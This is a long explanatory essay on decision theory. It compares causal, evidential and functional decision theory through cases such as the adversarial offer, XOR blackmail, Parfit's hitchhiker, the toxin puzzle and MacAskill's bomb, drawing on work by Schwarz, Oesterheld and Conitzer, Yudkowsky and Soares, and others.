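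Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, makes the point with a predictor that predicts the agent's choice before the agent is born. Nothing the agent does can influence that prediction, so the agent ends up with $1,000 however good it is at binding itself. The only exception is an agent that thinks it might be a simulation inside the predictor, as in Neal's analysis, because its choice might then cause the prediction.

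Son of CDT is thus quite different from an agent that follows functional decision theory (FDT), which would take one box from both predictors because both modelled its decision procedure. One-boxers find it arbitrary that so much money should depend on whether a predictor did its work on Tuesday or Thursday, but causal theorists think the day matters because it determines what the agent can still change.

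The agent also has to know which problems to prepare for. Some philosophers, including Wolfgang Spohn, think we should all bind ourselves to one-boxing now, in case we ever face Newcomb's problem. Schwarz objects with a case he calls *Newcomb's Revenge*. The boxes look the same, but the demon put the million in the second box only if she thinks you would take *both* boxes in the original Newcomb's problem. Everyone should take both boxes here, including people who have bound themselves to one-boxing in the original. With a perfect predictor, committed one-boxers get $1,000 and committed two-boxers get $1,001,000.

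Being a one-boxer gains $999,000 in Newcomb's problem and loses $1,000,000 in the Revenge, so it pays only if Newcomb's problem is slightly more probable than the Revenge. Schwarz sees no reason to think it is. A reader of his blog replied that people often reward those they judge trustworthy, and that these situations resemble Newcomb's problem, whereas demons who punish trustworthiness are rare. Schwarz answered that real people also care about integrity, reputation and each other, so everyday cases of trust may not be Newcomb problems at all. The reader still seems right about which is more common. If anyone ever bases a large reward on such a prediction, they are more likely to reward restraint than to punish it.

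### The adversarial offer

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a case in which a causal agent hands over money that it was free to keep. This is more embarrassing for the agent's defenders than Newcomb's problem, where the agent still gains $1,000 and they can blame the predictor for the missing million.

In their *adversarial offer*, a seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may buy at most one. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy. Both people believe that her prediction is right with probability 0.75, and he has no source of randomness that she can't predict.

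Whichever box he buys, there is a 75% chance that she predicted his choice and left that box empty. The box is worth 0.25 × $3 = $0.75 on average, so his average loss is $0.25. An evidential agent takes this into account before choosing and buys nothing.

A causal agent instead values the boxes using the probabilities he has before he treats his own choice as evidence. The seller left at most one box empty, because she can't have predicted that he would buy both. His probabilities that each box is full must therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one of them must be 0.5 or more. He values that box at no less than 0.5 × $3 = $1.50, so he expects a profit of at least $0.50 and buys it. Once he has paid, he can treat his purchase as evidence, and he then agrees with the seller that the box is worth only $0.75.

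The seller doesn't need to be this accurate. If the buyer always buys a box, she would be right half the time by choosing at random which box to leave empty, so any accuracy above that is enough. At 60% accuracy, she could put in $2.25 instead of $3. The buyer would expect a profit of at least 12.5 cents but would lose 10 cents on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer think this makes the case more serious in practice than Newcomb's problem. Few people would spend a million dollars to test someone's decision theory, but anyone who can predict a causal agent has a reason to set up an adversarial offer.

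### Paying to avoid the offer

Oesterheld and Conitzer then add an earlier choice. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she lets the buyer pay $0.20 to cancel Tuesday's offer. She has not tried to predict whether he will pay, and he can't commit on Monday to what he will do on Tuesday.

| Monday | Tuesday | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| Pays $0.20 | No offer | −$0.20 |
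| Refuses | Buys a box | −$0.25 |
| Refuses | Buys nothing | $0 |

The buyer prefers the last row, but he knows he will buy a box if he gets the chance. On Monday he treats Tuesday's purchase like any other event he can forecast, so he accepts that the box he buys will probably be empty. He pays because losing $0.20 is better than losing an average of $0.25, even though he could have refused both offers at no cost.

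A *Dutch book* is a set of transactions that guarantees a loss to someone who finds each of them acceptable. The seller couldn't have made one simply by charging a small fee to take the box back after the sale, because a buyer who foresaw that he would return the box might not have bought it.

An evidential agent would also pay on Monday if it expected to follow CDT on Tuesday. The problem therefore comes from Tuesday's purchase, and paying on Monday is a sensible way to limit the loss.

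Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a theory they call policy-CDT, under which the agent chooses a whole policy at the start and does on Tuesday what it would have bound itself to do on Monday. This agent refuses to pay the 20 cents, because buying nothing is better than paying to buy nothing. But its policy can't influence Sunday's prediction, so it still buys a box and loses 25 cents on average.

Policy-CDT also makes the agent's choice depend on irrelevant details. Suppose an agent decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor examines the agent on Friday, and the agent faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. If the agent follows the policy it judged best on Thursday, it takes one box. Without the peppermint, its first decision would have come on Saturday, and it would have taken both boxes.

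A causal theorist might answer that everyone already accepts this sort of inconsistency, since the agent that pays on Sunday to be bound would otherwise take both boxes on Tuesday. Oesterheld and Conitzer think the cases differ. In Newcomb's problem, the agent loses its influence over the box when the predictor examines it, which explains why its earlier and later judgements disagree. In the adversarial offer, the buyer learns nothing and loses no influence between Monday and Tuesday. He judges the purchase differently only because it is a future act on Monday and the present one on Tuesday.

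### Whether the buyer can be unpredictable

The seller makes a profit only if she can predict the buyer. If he chose between the boxes by flipping a fair coin, she would be right half the time and he would gain $0.50 on average. Neal argues that in a similar problem, any realistic person who reasoned by CDT would go back and forth until the choice was effectively random, so forbidding randomisation would amount to forbidding CDT. He suggests that the same might be true of the adversarial offer, but doesn't claim to have shown it.

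Oesterheld and Conitzer have several answers to this kind of defence. People are fairly predictable even when it costs them money. They mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly won 61% more often than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds. A deterministic computer program is completely predictable to anyone who has its source code, and it would be odd to conclude that it therefore can't follow CDT. A causal agent also never *strictly* prefers tossing the coin to each of the two boxes. It may toss the coin if the boxes seem equally good, but it may just as well take the box that comes first in the alphabet. Finally, a seller who can see the buyer toss a coin could empty both boxes whenever that happens, which would give a causal agent a reason not to toss it.

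A different defence is to change how a causal agent deliberates. An act is *ratifiable* if it still looks best by the causal formula once the agent is sure it will do it. Buying the first box is not ratifiable, because if the buyer is sure he will buy it, it is worth 75 cents to him and the other box is worth at least $2.25. Buying the second box is not ratifiable for the same reason. Buying nothing is not ratifiable either, because if he is sure he will buy nothing, he should think both boxes are probably full.

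Schwarz builds on this reasoning in *More troublesome sequential choices*. He thinks that an act must maximise expected utility at the time of choice, when the agent's beliefs already reflect what it is about to do. On this version of CDT, the agent can't rationally settle on either box or on buying nothing, so it should stay undecided. If the predictor can't foresee how the indecision will end, the agent makes a profit on average and has no reason to pay the 20 cents. If the predictor can foresee it, no state of mind is stable. Schwarz suggests that buying nothing is still intuitively better in that case, or perhaps that rationality neither permits nor forbids any of the options. If the agent knew it was going to do something as foolish as buying a box, it would be fine to pay the 20 cents to stop itself.

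This answers the charge that CDT *requires* the agent to throw money away, but it helps less with the deterministic program, whose indecision the seller can foresee. For that program, Schwarz has to rely on an intuition that buying nothing is better, which does not follow from the causal formula.

Oesterheld and Conitzer mention another change to CDT that would keep two-boxing. The agent could consider several sets of probabilities and judge each option by its lowest expected value across them. Each box is probably empty under at least one set, so the agent buys neither. It still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because two-boxing is better by $1,000 under every set. This seems a reasonable repair, though it gives up the single probability function that CDT normally uses.

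### XOR blackmail

Evidential decision theory (EDT) avoids the adversarial offer but has a similar problem. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a homeowner who hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor with a reputation for honesty finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts what she would do if she received a certain letter. In the letter, he asks for $1,000 and explains that he sent it only because exactly one of two things is true: either there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she will not. The problem is called *XOR blackmail* because XOR, or "exclusive or", means that exactly one of two things is true.

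An evidential homeowner pays once she has the letter, because given that she pays, there are no termites and she loses $1,000, while given that she refuses, there are termites and she loses $1,000,000. But paying doesn't affect whether there are termites. To see what paying costs her, suppose that the rumour has a 1% chance of being true and that the predictor makes no mistakes.

| | Termites (1%) | No termites (99%) | Average loss |
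|---|---|---|---|
| Would pay | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | Letter, loses $1,000 | $10,990 |
| Would refuse | Letter, loses $1,000,000 | No letter, loses $0 | $10,000 |

Before any letter arrives, the evidential homeowner would therefore spend up to $990 to bind herself to refuse. Once she has read the letter, refusing would be terrible news, so she no longer wants to be bound. The causal agent facing the two boxes also stops wanting to be bound, but it does so once it can no longer influence the prediction.

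She can use a version of the argument from wealth to defend paying, since among people who receive the letter, those who pay lose $1,000 and those who refuse lose a million. The reply, much like the two-boxer's, is that payers receive the letter only when their houses are sound, and refusers only when theirs are infested. If we compare 1,000 payers with 1,000 refusers, about ten houses in each group will have termites, but the payers will also lose a total of $990,000 to the blackmailer.

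A causal agent refuses to pay because the payment has no effect on the termites. An FDT agent also refuses, but because it treats its response as helping to determine whether the letter arrives. The tickle defence does not help EDT here, because an EDT homeowner pays even if she knows her own mind perfectly. MIRI, the research institute where Yudkowsky and Soares worked, therefore presents the case as a more exact test of where EDT goes wrong.

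In an earlier version, from *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), the victim is an AI system that trades stocks. It assigns a 0.4% probability to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher who has its source code can extract a large sum from it whenever there is no scandal, which is 99.6% of the time.

EDT can also lead an agent to lose money when there is no blackmailer. Meacham discusses a case by Frank Arntzenius in which an agent bets on ten baseball games between the Yankees and the Red Sox. The Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each game. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether it will win the bet it is about to place. Given either announcement, an evidential agent prefers the Red Sox bet, which wins more or loses less. It therefore always bets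 on the Red Sox and loses $7 on average over the ten games. A causal agent ignores the announcements, always bets on the Yankees and gains $7 on average. Before the first game, the evidential agent would have paid up to $14 to be made to bet on the Yankees every time.

### Is it the theory's fault?

If both theories lead to losses that binding would prevent, perhaps the agents' only problem is that they can't bind themselves. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003) defend CDT this way in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, using cases with infinitely many choices. In one, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, so that he soon finishes. She may eat as many as she likes, but if she eats infinitely many, God will expel her from the Garden.

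Meacham values the pieces at 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and expulsion at −10. If Eve is sure that taking a piece will not affect what she does about the others, she is better off taking it, whatever she does later. The same is true of every piece, so she takes them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. If she could bind herself to stop after 100 pieces, she would get almost the whole apple and stay in the Garden.

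Arntzenius and his co-authors accept that an Eve who can't bind herself is rationally required to get herself expelled. To make this easier to believe, they imagine an infinite series of advisers in separate cubicles, each advising her on one piece. Each adviser wants the best for Eve and can't influence the others, so each should tell her to take the piece. Arntzenius and his co-authors conclude that Eve is punished for being unable to bind herself, not for being irrational.

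Meacham gives the name "Binding Principle" to the general idea that a theory's bad results don't count against it if they arise only for agents who can't bind themselves. He rejects the principle because the fact that Eve would be fine if she could bind herself shows only that she would be fine in a different situation. Similarly, we can't excuse a theory's bad advice to ordinary agents on the grounds that omniscient agents would not need it.

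The principle would not even help CDT much against EDT, its main rival. If EDT's defenders may assume that their agents can bind themselves, the baseball case is no longer a problem for EDT. But a CDT agent that can bind itself still ends up poor when the predictor made its prediction before the agent was born. This is awkward for Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, who are causal decision theorists.

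Meacham does accept a weaker principle, that it is unfair to blame a particular theory for a bad result if no theory could avoid it without binding. But he thinks some theories can. Under his own example, *cohesive decision theory*, an agent should do whatever it would have bound itself to do at the start, judged by its initial beliefs. This closely resembles updateless decision theory. One could object that an agent should not be guided by beliefs it has since revised. Meacham replies that this objection assumes the reasonable act is the one with the highest expected utility by current beliefs, which is the point in dispute. That is fair, but it leaves him with only our intuitions about cases to show that his theory is better.

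### The later self as another agent

Causal decision theorists usually reply that wanting to be bound does not show that the later choice would be irrational. Consider a shopkeeper who wants thieves to believe that she will prosecute every theft. She would pay for a system that made prosecution automatic. Suppose that, without one, she catches a child who has stolen a chocolate bar. Prosecuting would cost her $500, and nobody else will ever hear what she did. It was sensible for her to want the system, because it could have deterred the theft, and it is also sensible to let the child go, because prosecuting now can't undo it.

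According to Oesterheld and Conitzer, James Joyce agrees in his 1999 defence of CDT that an agent facing Newcomb's problem should commit to one-boxing before the predictor observes it, and holds that taking both boxes afterwards makes the best of the situation. Joyce has also written about agents that, like the buyer in the adversarial offer, can foresee regretting whatever they choose.

Arif Ahmed tries to undermine this defence in *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014). The main argument for two-boxing is that you should not do something if you know that a particular alternative would leave you better off. Ahmed argues that whatever supports this principle for single acts should also support it for sequences of acts, and that causal agents violate the sequential version.

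His example is *Newcomb Insurance*. The first box is empty, and the second contains $100 only if the predictor expected you to take one box. After you choose, but before you see what is inside, you must bet on whether the prediction was right. A bet that it was right wins $25 or loses $75. A bet that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

| | Predicted one box | Predicted two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet "right" | $125 | −$75 |
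| One box, bet "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Two boxes, bet "right" | $25 | $25 |
| Two boxes, bet "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |

When the time comes to bet, you should bet "right", because the predictor is almost always right. But in both columns, the last row is better than the first, and the second row is better than the third. So whichever boxes you take, betting "right" gives you a sequence you know is worse than another you could have carried out.

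Schwarz replies in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, whose title refers to Ahmed's book. He argues that the principle for single acts is about making the most of what you control *now*. You don't now control your later choices, so you should treat them like another agent's. Two players who defect in a prisoner's dilemma know that they would both have done better if both had cooperated, but neither could have brought that about alone. Likewise, someone who has taken one box and is about to bet can't go back and take two.

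The sequence Ahmed criticises also does not lose money. On the version of CDT that Schwarz prefers, you take one box, bet "right" and almost certainly collect $125. You could have had $175 only if the predictor had been wrong about you. So Newcomb Insurance shows that causal agents can break an attractive rule about plans, but not that breaking it makes them poorer.

A case by J. Dmitri Gallow (2021) is harder to dismiss because the agent does lose money. You take one of three boxes, A, B or C, and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next one (A for B, B for C, or C for A). The predictor has put nothing in the box she expects you to end up with, $100 in the one after it, and a debt of $100 in the remaining one. Suppose you have taken A. If you are going to keep it, A probably contains nothing and B contains $100, so swapping would leave you $40 better off. If you are going to swap, A probably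 contains the debt and B contains nothing, so swapping still leaves you $40 better off. A causal agent always swaps, and with a perfect predictor it always loses $60. An evidential agent keeps its box and breaks even.

Gallow compares the agent's earlier and later selves to people who each act rationally but together ruin a shared resource. Schwarz doesn't think this can be the explanation, because both selves want only to maximise the same payoff, and people who care only about the same total have no reason to work against each other. Oesterheld and Conitzer raise a similar difficulty with a married couple. In their example, the buyer's wife makes Monday's decision in the adversarial offer. She will pay 20 cents to keep him from a purchase that he will consider profitable, which is strange because they share a bank account, all their beliefs and a commitment to CDT.

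Schwarz answers Gallow's case with the reply that causal theorists give to the argument from wealth, which is that causal agents lose because they face worse boxes. If we watched many people play, we would see that the predictor puts a debt in the boxes that causal agents pick first and nothing in the ones that evidential agents pick. This reply is consistent, but it will persuade only those who already accept it in Newcomb's problem.

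## Parfit's hitchhiker and the transparent boxes

A woman is dying in the desert when a driver stops. The driver will take her to town only if she agrees to withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. Nobody can make her pay once they arrive, but the driver can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Derek Parfit devised the case, and Yudkowsky and Soares supply these figures and count death as a loss of $1,000,000. Once the woman is in town, should she pay?

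We can work out what an agent will do by starting at the end and reasoning backwards. Once the agent is in town, it is safe whatever it does next, so paying costs $1,000 and brings it nothing. A causal agent keeps the money. An evidential agent does too, because it already knows that the driver rescued it, so paying would give it no new evidence about the rescue. In the desert, an agent that can foresee this knows that it won't pay, so it can only get a lift by lying. The driver will almost certainly notice the lie and drive off.

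The driver occasionally misjudges people, so each policy has two possible results.

| | Driver is right (99%) | Driver is wrong (1%) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would pay | Rescue, loses $1,000 | No rescue, loses $1,000,000 | $10,990 |
| Would refuse | No rescue, loses $1,000,000 | Rescue, loses $0 | $990,000 |

Travellers who would pay do better on average as long as the driver is right more than about 50.025% of the time. CDT and EDT agents would both sign an enforceable contract in the desert. Without one, both expect to refuse to pay, and they probably die.

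### Two full boxes

The transparent Newcomb problem has the same structure. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss Gary Drescher's version. The agent can see into both boxes. The predictor put $1,000,000 in the second box only if she expected the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. The agent sees two full boxes. A causal agent takes both, because $1,001,000 is more than $1,000,000. An evidential agent does the same, since the contents are no longer in doubt.

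The predictor's rule needs careful wording. If she simply forecast whether the agent would take one box, an agent could make every forecast wrong by taking both boxes when the second was full and only the second when it was empty. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, avoid this problem by making the forecast depend on the agent's *decision rule*, which specifies how it would respond to each thing it might see. A predictor who considers only what the agent would do on seeing a full second box can correctly forecast that this agent would take both, and so she leaves the second box empty.

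Seeing two full boxes corresponds to arriving in town, and the $1,000 left behind corresponds to the fare. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, an agent that would leave the $1,000 averages 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = $990,010. The second term covers the cases where the predictor wrongly leaves the second box empty and the agent takes the $1,000. An agent that would take both boxes averages 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = $11,000. These averages fall short of $1,001,000, the most anyone can win, by $10,990 and $990,000, which are the same as the hitchhiker's average losses.

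Even so, many people would pay the driver but take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that the wording causes this difference, because the boxes make people picture the money and the desert makes them picture dying. A hitchhiker who didn't pay would also be cheating someone who saved her life. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that we shouldn't put much faith in intuitions that change so easily.

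The moral difference may deserve more weight than that. If the woman would mind breaking her promise more than losing $1,000, she should pay under CDT too. Schwarz makes the general point in *On Functional Decision Theory*, which he wrote after refereeing Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal. To build an agent that does well in a world like ours, he would keep CDT and make the agent care about other people. The agent could also be vengeful enough to prefer ruin to giving in to a blackmailer. It would still take both transparent boxes, but he thinks that situation practically never arises. This is sensible advice for building agents, but it doesn't settle what a purely selfish traveller should do.

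EDT has a further difficulty with the transparent boxes. An evidential agent takes only the second box when it is opaque, averaging $990,000, but takes both when it is transparent, averaging $11,000. It would therefore pay up to $979,000 for a blindfold, provided the predictor took the blindfold into account. Yudkowsky and Soares find this alarming, because economists usually assume that a rational agent never expects to be worse off for learning something. A causal agent has no use for the blindfold, since it takes both boxes either way.

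### Intending to drink the toxin

The driver wants to know whether the woman means what she says, so her survival depends on whether she can sincerely intend to pay, given that she will have no reason to do so in town. Kavka's *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983) is about the same problem. In it, a billionaire offers a million dollars for intending to drink a toxin, not for drinking it. If he paid people for drinking it, almost anyone would accept a day's illness for the money. The money is harder to win when he pays for the intention alone, even though that offer looks more generous.

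Kavka argues that at midnight the agent can already see that it will have no reason to drink the next afternoon, so if it is rational, it expects not to drink. But nobody can intend to do something they are sure they won't do. According to *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?*, most philosophers agree that an ordinary rational agent couldn't form the intention just by deciding to, even though it has excellent reasons to form it.

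According to Mele (1992), in *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs*, this is puzzling because the agent seems to have an excellent reason to intend an act but no reason to do it. A similar problem can arise with beliefs. If someone offers you a million dollars to believe that the moon is made of cheese, you have a good reason to want the belief but no evidence that it is true, and you can't produce the belief just by thinking about the money.

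The answers of Kavka and Gauthier are easiest to compare in a table, with drinking again costing as much as a loss of $10,000.

| | Intends to drink | Doesn't intend to drink |
|---|---|---|
| Drinks | $990,000 | −$10,000 |
| Doesn't drink | $1,000,000 | $0 |

Kavka in effect rules out the whole first column, because a rational agent can't have the intention to drink. This leaves $0 as the best result. Gauthier rules out only the $1,000,000. He holds that when the afternoon comes, the rational act is the one that makes the agent's life go best among those compatible with its commitment. An agent that sincerely intended to drink should therefore drink. Because it can foresee this, it can intend to drink, and it ends up with $990,000.

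The difficulty is to explain why the commitment should still restrict the agent once the money is in the bank. The agent could change its mind, keep the money and avoid a day of illness. Gauthier can answer that agents who reason this way never get the money. But this shows only that it is good to *be* an agent that drinks, and in the afternoon the agent has to decide whether to drink. It can be rational to cause oneself to act irrationally. The man in Parfit's robbery was right to take the drug, but that doesn't make what he did under its influence rational.

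Gauthier could reply that the drug works by disabling the man's judgement, whereas a plan works through it. That difference is real, but it doesn't give the man a reason to drink. *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle* (Mele 1996) also criticises Gauthier and McClennen on the link between rationally forming an intention and rationally carrying it out.

Still, Gauthier seems right that an agent whose theory of rational choice recommended drinking could expect to drink, and so could intend to. Similarly, a traveller whose theory recommended paying could truthfully tell the driver that she would pay. Whether a rational agent can have these intentions therefore depends on which theory of rational choice is correct.

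### Functional decision theory

FDT recommends paying the driver. It relies on a kind of dependence broader than causation. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the world both display 7,336 when someone enters 6,288 + 1,048. Neither affects the other, but both results depend on the same sum. Yudkowsky and Soares call this *subjunctive dependence*. When two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both depends subjunctively on that function.

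Ordinary causal dependence is a special case. If a scribe writes down whatever a calculator displays, what she writes also depends on the sum. A coincidental match isn't dependence, so if both calculators happen to be pink, replacing one with a green calculator would leave the other pink.

Under all three theories, the agent observes x and then picks the act a with the highest expected value V. They differ in how the agent works out that value:

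- EDT: E(V | OBS = x, ACT = a)
- CDT: E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x)
- FDT: E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

Here "do" means setting a variable from outside and recalculating only what depends on it. P is the agent's probabilities, and G is a graph of dependencies, including logical ones. FDT(P, G, x) is a variable in the agent's model that represents the output of its own decision procedure when it observes x.

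The third formula differs from the second in two ways. First, a causal agent imagines changing its physical act, while an FDT agent imagines changing the output of its decision procedure and everything that depends on that output. Second, the FDT formula has no separate term for the observation. A causal agent that sees a full box rules out every possibility in which the box is empty, whereas an FDT agent asks what its procedure should output *when it sees a full box* and still counts the possibility that it never sees one.

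So when an FDT agent facing two full boxes imagines taking both, it imagines a situation in which one box would probably be empty. Leaving the $1,000 is worth $990,010 and taking both boxes is worth $11,000, as before, so the agent leaves the $1,000. It pays the driver for the same reason. It would also drink the toxin if the billionaire detected intentions by modelling its decision procedure. This is Gauthier's answer, but FDT reaches it without a special rule about commitments. Schwarz notes that FDT closely resembles Gauthier's earlier work and Justin Fisher's "disposition-based" decision theory.

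Yudkowsky and Soares also apply FDT to *mechanical blackmail*. A blackmailer has a program that will publish a secret, costing her and the victim $1,000,000 each, unless the victim sends her $1,000 within a day. She can't stop the program herself once it starts, so she starts it only if she predicts that the victim will pay. Victims who follow causal or evidential decision theory pay, because once the program is running they will lose either $1,000 or $1,000,000. An FDT agent refuses, because a blackmailer who predicts a refusal won't start the program.

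Whether an FDT agent refuses depends on how accurate the blackmailer is. If she wrongly targets 0.09% of those who would refuse, refusing costs $900 on average, so the agent refuses rather than pay $1,000. If she wrongly targets 0.11% of them, refusing costs $1,100 on average, so the agent pays.

These are the choices the three theories recommend in the cases so far, with EDT in its simple form, without the tickle defence:

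| | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Both boxes | One box | One box |
| Smoking lesion | Smoke | Abstain | Smoke |
| XOR blackmail | Refuse | Pay | Refuse |
| Parfit's hitchhiker | Refuse | Refuse | Pay |
| Transparent boxes | Both boxes | Both boxes | One box |
| Mechanical blackmail | Pay | Pay | Refuse |

Levinstein and Soares (2020) presented FDT in a philosophy journal paper called *Cheating Death in Damascus*. The title comes from a story about a man who meets Death in Damascus, learns that Death is coming for him tomorrow, and flees to Aleppo, where Death was expecting him. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, Death predicts perfectly and fleeing costs $1,000. An FDT agent stays and saves the $1,000, since Death will be in whichever city the agent chooses.

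A causal agent treats Death's location as independent of its choice. If it expects to stay, it prefers to flee, and vice versa. If it decides by a method that Joyce recommends, it ends up 50.05% likely to stay. Someone then offers it a truly random coin for $1. Death can't foresee how the coin will land, so tossing it would give the agent an even chance of survival. The agent declines because it calculates that it already has about that chance. Like the adversarial offer, this case is awkward for CDT even if one thinks that two-boxing is correct.

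### Where each theory intervenes

MacDermott and colleagues use *mechanised causal graphs* to show what separates the theories. An ordinary graph of Newcomb's problem has nodes for the decision (D), the prediction (P) and the agent's utility (U), with arrows from D and P to U. A mechanised graph gives each of these nodes a *mechanism*, a second node that sets how the first responds to its inputs. The decision's mechanism is the agent's decision rule, R. One arrow runs from R to D because the rule determines the decision, and another runs from R to the prediction's mechanism because the prediction depends on the rule.

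With these nodes, an agent evaluates its options in the following ways:

- EDT: E(U | D = d, observations)
- CDT: E(U | do(D = d), observations)
- FDT: E(U | do(R = r))

To an evidential agent, one-boxing looks good because the decision D is evidence about the rule R, which is evidence about the prediction, and the prediction affects the utility. A causal agent sets D directly, which cuts the arrow from R to D. The decision carries no information about the rule, so the agent takes both boxes. An FDT agent sets R itself, which changes both the decision and the prediction, so it takes one box.

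If the boxes are transparent, the graph has another arrow, from P to D, because the agent sees the result of the prediction before it chooses. An evidential agent now treats the prediction as given, so its decision is no further evidence about the money and it takes both boxes, but an FDT agent doesn't treat the prediction as given and still takes only one box.

MacDermott and colleagues then separate two questions behind these formulas. The first is whether the agent conditions on its act, intervenes on it in a physical causal graph, or intervenes in a graph that includes logical dependence. The second is whether the agent chooses an act in light of what it has seen (*updateful*) or a whole rule without taking its observations as given (*updateless*). Combining the answers gives six theories.

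| | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Both boxes |
| CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes |
| Updateful FDT | One box | Both boxes |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box |
| FDT | One box | One box |

Only the three updateless theories recommend leaving the $1,000 in the transparent case. FDT's verdict therefore comes from ignoring the observation and does not require logical dependence. Updateless CDT, however, recommends taking one box only because the graph allows the agent's rule to influence the forecast. In the adversarial offer, the seller made her prediction before the buyer chose any policy, so the buyer still bought a box under a similar theory.

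The theories also require different kinds of knowledge. An evidential agent can learn what it needs by watching similar agents choose. A causal agent needs something more like a randomised trial, in which an outsider assigns acts in a way the predictor can't foresee. For updateless CDT, the outsider would assign decision rules. But MacDermott and colleagues think nobody can yet say, even in principle, how an FDT agent would find out what depends logically on its decision procedure. They suggest updateless EDT instead, because it needs only observational data and seems to differ from FDT only in cases that may not be well defined, such as the smoking lesion.

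### The bomb

A hitchhiker who pays in town loses $1,000. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher William MacAskill describes a case in which an agent dies because it follows FDT.

An agent must take one of two open boxes. The right-hand box is empty and costs $100 to take. The left-hand box is free, but the agent can see that it contains a bomb, which will burn the agent to death if it takes that box. A predictor, now long dead, simulated the agent to predict which box it would take. She put the bomb in the left-hand box if she predicted "right" and left that box empty if she predicted "left". She makes a mistake only once in a trillion trillion cases. She left a note saying she had predicted "right". The agent is the last person in the universe and will never face another prediction, so its choice can't affect its reputation.

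Under CDT and EDT, the agent pays the $100. Under FDT it takes the bomb, because if its decision procedure outputs "left", the simulation would have output "left" too, and there would almost certainly have been no bomb. MacAskill thinks this breaks *Guaranteed Payoffs*, a principle he believes any decision theory should respect. Under this principle, an agent that is certain what state the world is in and what each act would bring should take the act with the best result.

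FDT's answer is easy to defend if we evaluate it from before the prediction is made. Agents disposed to take the right-hand box always lose $100, while those disposed to take the left-hand box lose nothing, except for a 1 in 10²⁴ chance of burning to death. Paying $100 to avoid that chance is worthwhile only if the agent values its life at more than $10²⁶, roughly a trillion times the annual output of the world economy.

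Abram Demski takes this view in a comment on MacAskill's critique. He argues that we should judge a choice by the probabilities that applied before the agent observed anything, since the predictor's error rate is stated in terms of those probabilities. He adds that anyone who poses a decision problem should be able to say how agents predictably get into it. If a trillion trillion agents who would take the left-hand box met this predictor, only about one would see a bomb, and the others would each save $100. Demski objects that MacAskill has described only the unlucky agent.

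MacAskill objects that judging by earlier probabilities gives silly results in other cases. Suppose you expected to prefer avocado to hummus sandwiches, but you have now tasted both and prefer hummus. You should still choose avocado if you judge by your earlier probabilities. Demski has a good answer. The policy that looked best beforehand was to choose whichever sandwich you turned out to like, so an updateless agent also eats hummus. Updateless and ordinary agents differ only when what an agent sees depends on how it would respond.

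Demski's defence is consistent, but it gives the agent facing the bomb little reason to care about the other agents, who may not exist. The case also differs from the hitchhiker's, because by the time she pays, she has already benefited from being someone who would pay. Otherwise she would probably be dead. The agent who sees the bomb has gained nothing from its disposition and is about to die because of it. One could therefore think that the hitchhiker should pay and that this agent should take the right-hand box, although FDT doesn't allow this distinction.

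MacAskill doesn't specify what the simulated agent saw, and another commenter points out that this matters. If it saw no bomb, it took the left-hand box. A real agent who sees a bomb then knows that the predictor has made one of her rare mistakes, and that she never predicted how the agent would respond to a bomb. Even an updateless agent should then pay the $100.

If the simulated agent saw a bomb too, the agent making the choice can't be sure that it is the real agent. An agent disposed to take the left-hand box should think that it is almost certainly the simulation, because its real counterpart would hardly ever see a bomb. Taking the left-hand box is then nearly safe, and it saves the real agent $100. An agent disposed to take the right-hand box should think it has an even chance of being real, so it should pay the $100 for that box. Each disposition therefore looks sensible to an agent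 that has it. This reasoning assumes that a simulated agent cares what happens to the real one. If it cares only about itself, it has nothing to gain from the left-hand box and should pay the $100 in case it is real.

### What would this function output?

A different objection is that FDT doesn't give definite answers. The agent has to ask what would happen if its decision procedure had a different output. But the procedure is a mathematical function, so its output for a given input is as fixed as the sum of 6,288 and 1,048. If the function outputs "one box", supposing that it outputs "both boxes" means supposing something mathematically impossible.

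Schwarz compares this with proof by contradiction. A mathematician who assumes something false accepts whatever follows from it, and everything follows from a contradiction. By that standard, if FDT recommended two-boxing, the second box would be empty and would also contain a million dollars. He adds that an agent who supposes a mathematical falsehood while staying certain of elementary arithmetic no longer has coherent probabilities. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that a theorem Joyce proved in support of expected-utility theories also covers FDT. Schwarz doubts this because the theorem requires coherent probabilities.

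Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no satisfactory account of such suppositions, but reply that people reason with them anyway. For example, mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though its falsehood may well be impossible. The comparison is only partly helpful, because nobody knows whether the conjecture is true. An agent that hasn't finished deliberating is in a similar position about its own choice, but Yudkowsky and Soares also want an agent that is almost certain it will take one box to be able to work out what would happen if it took two.

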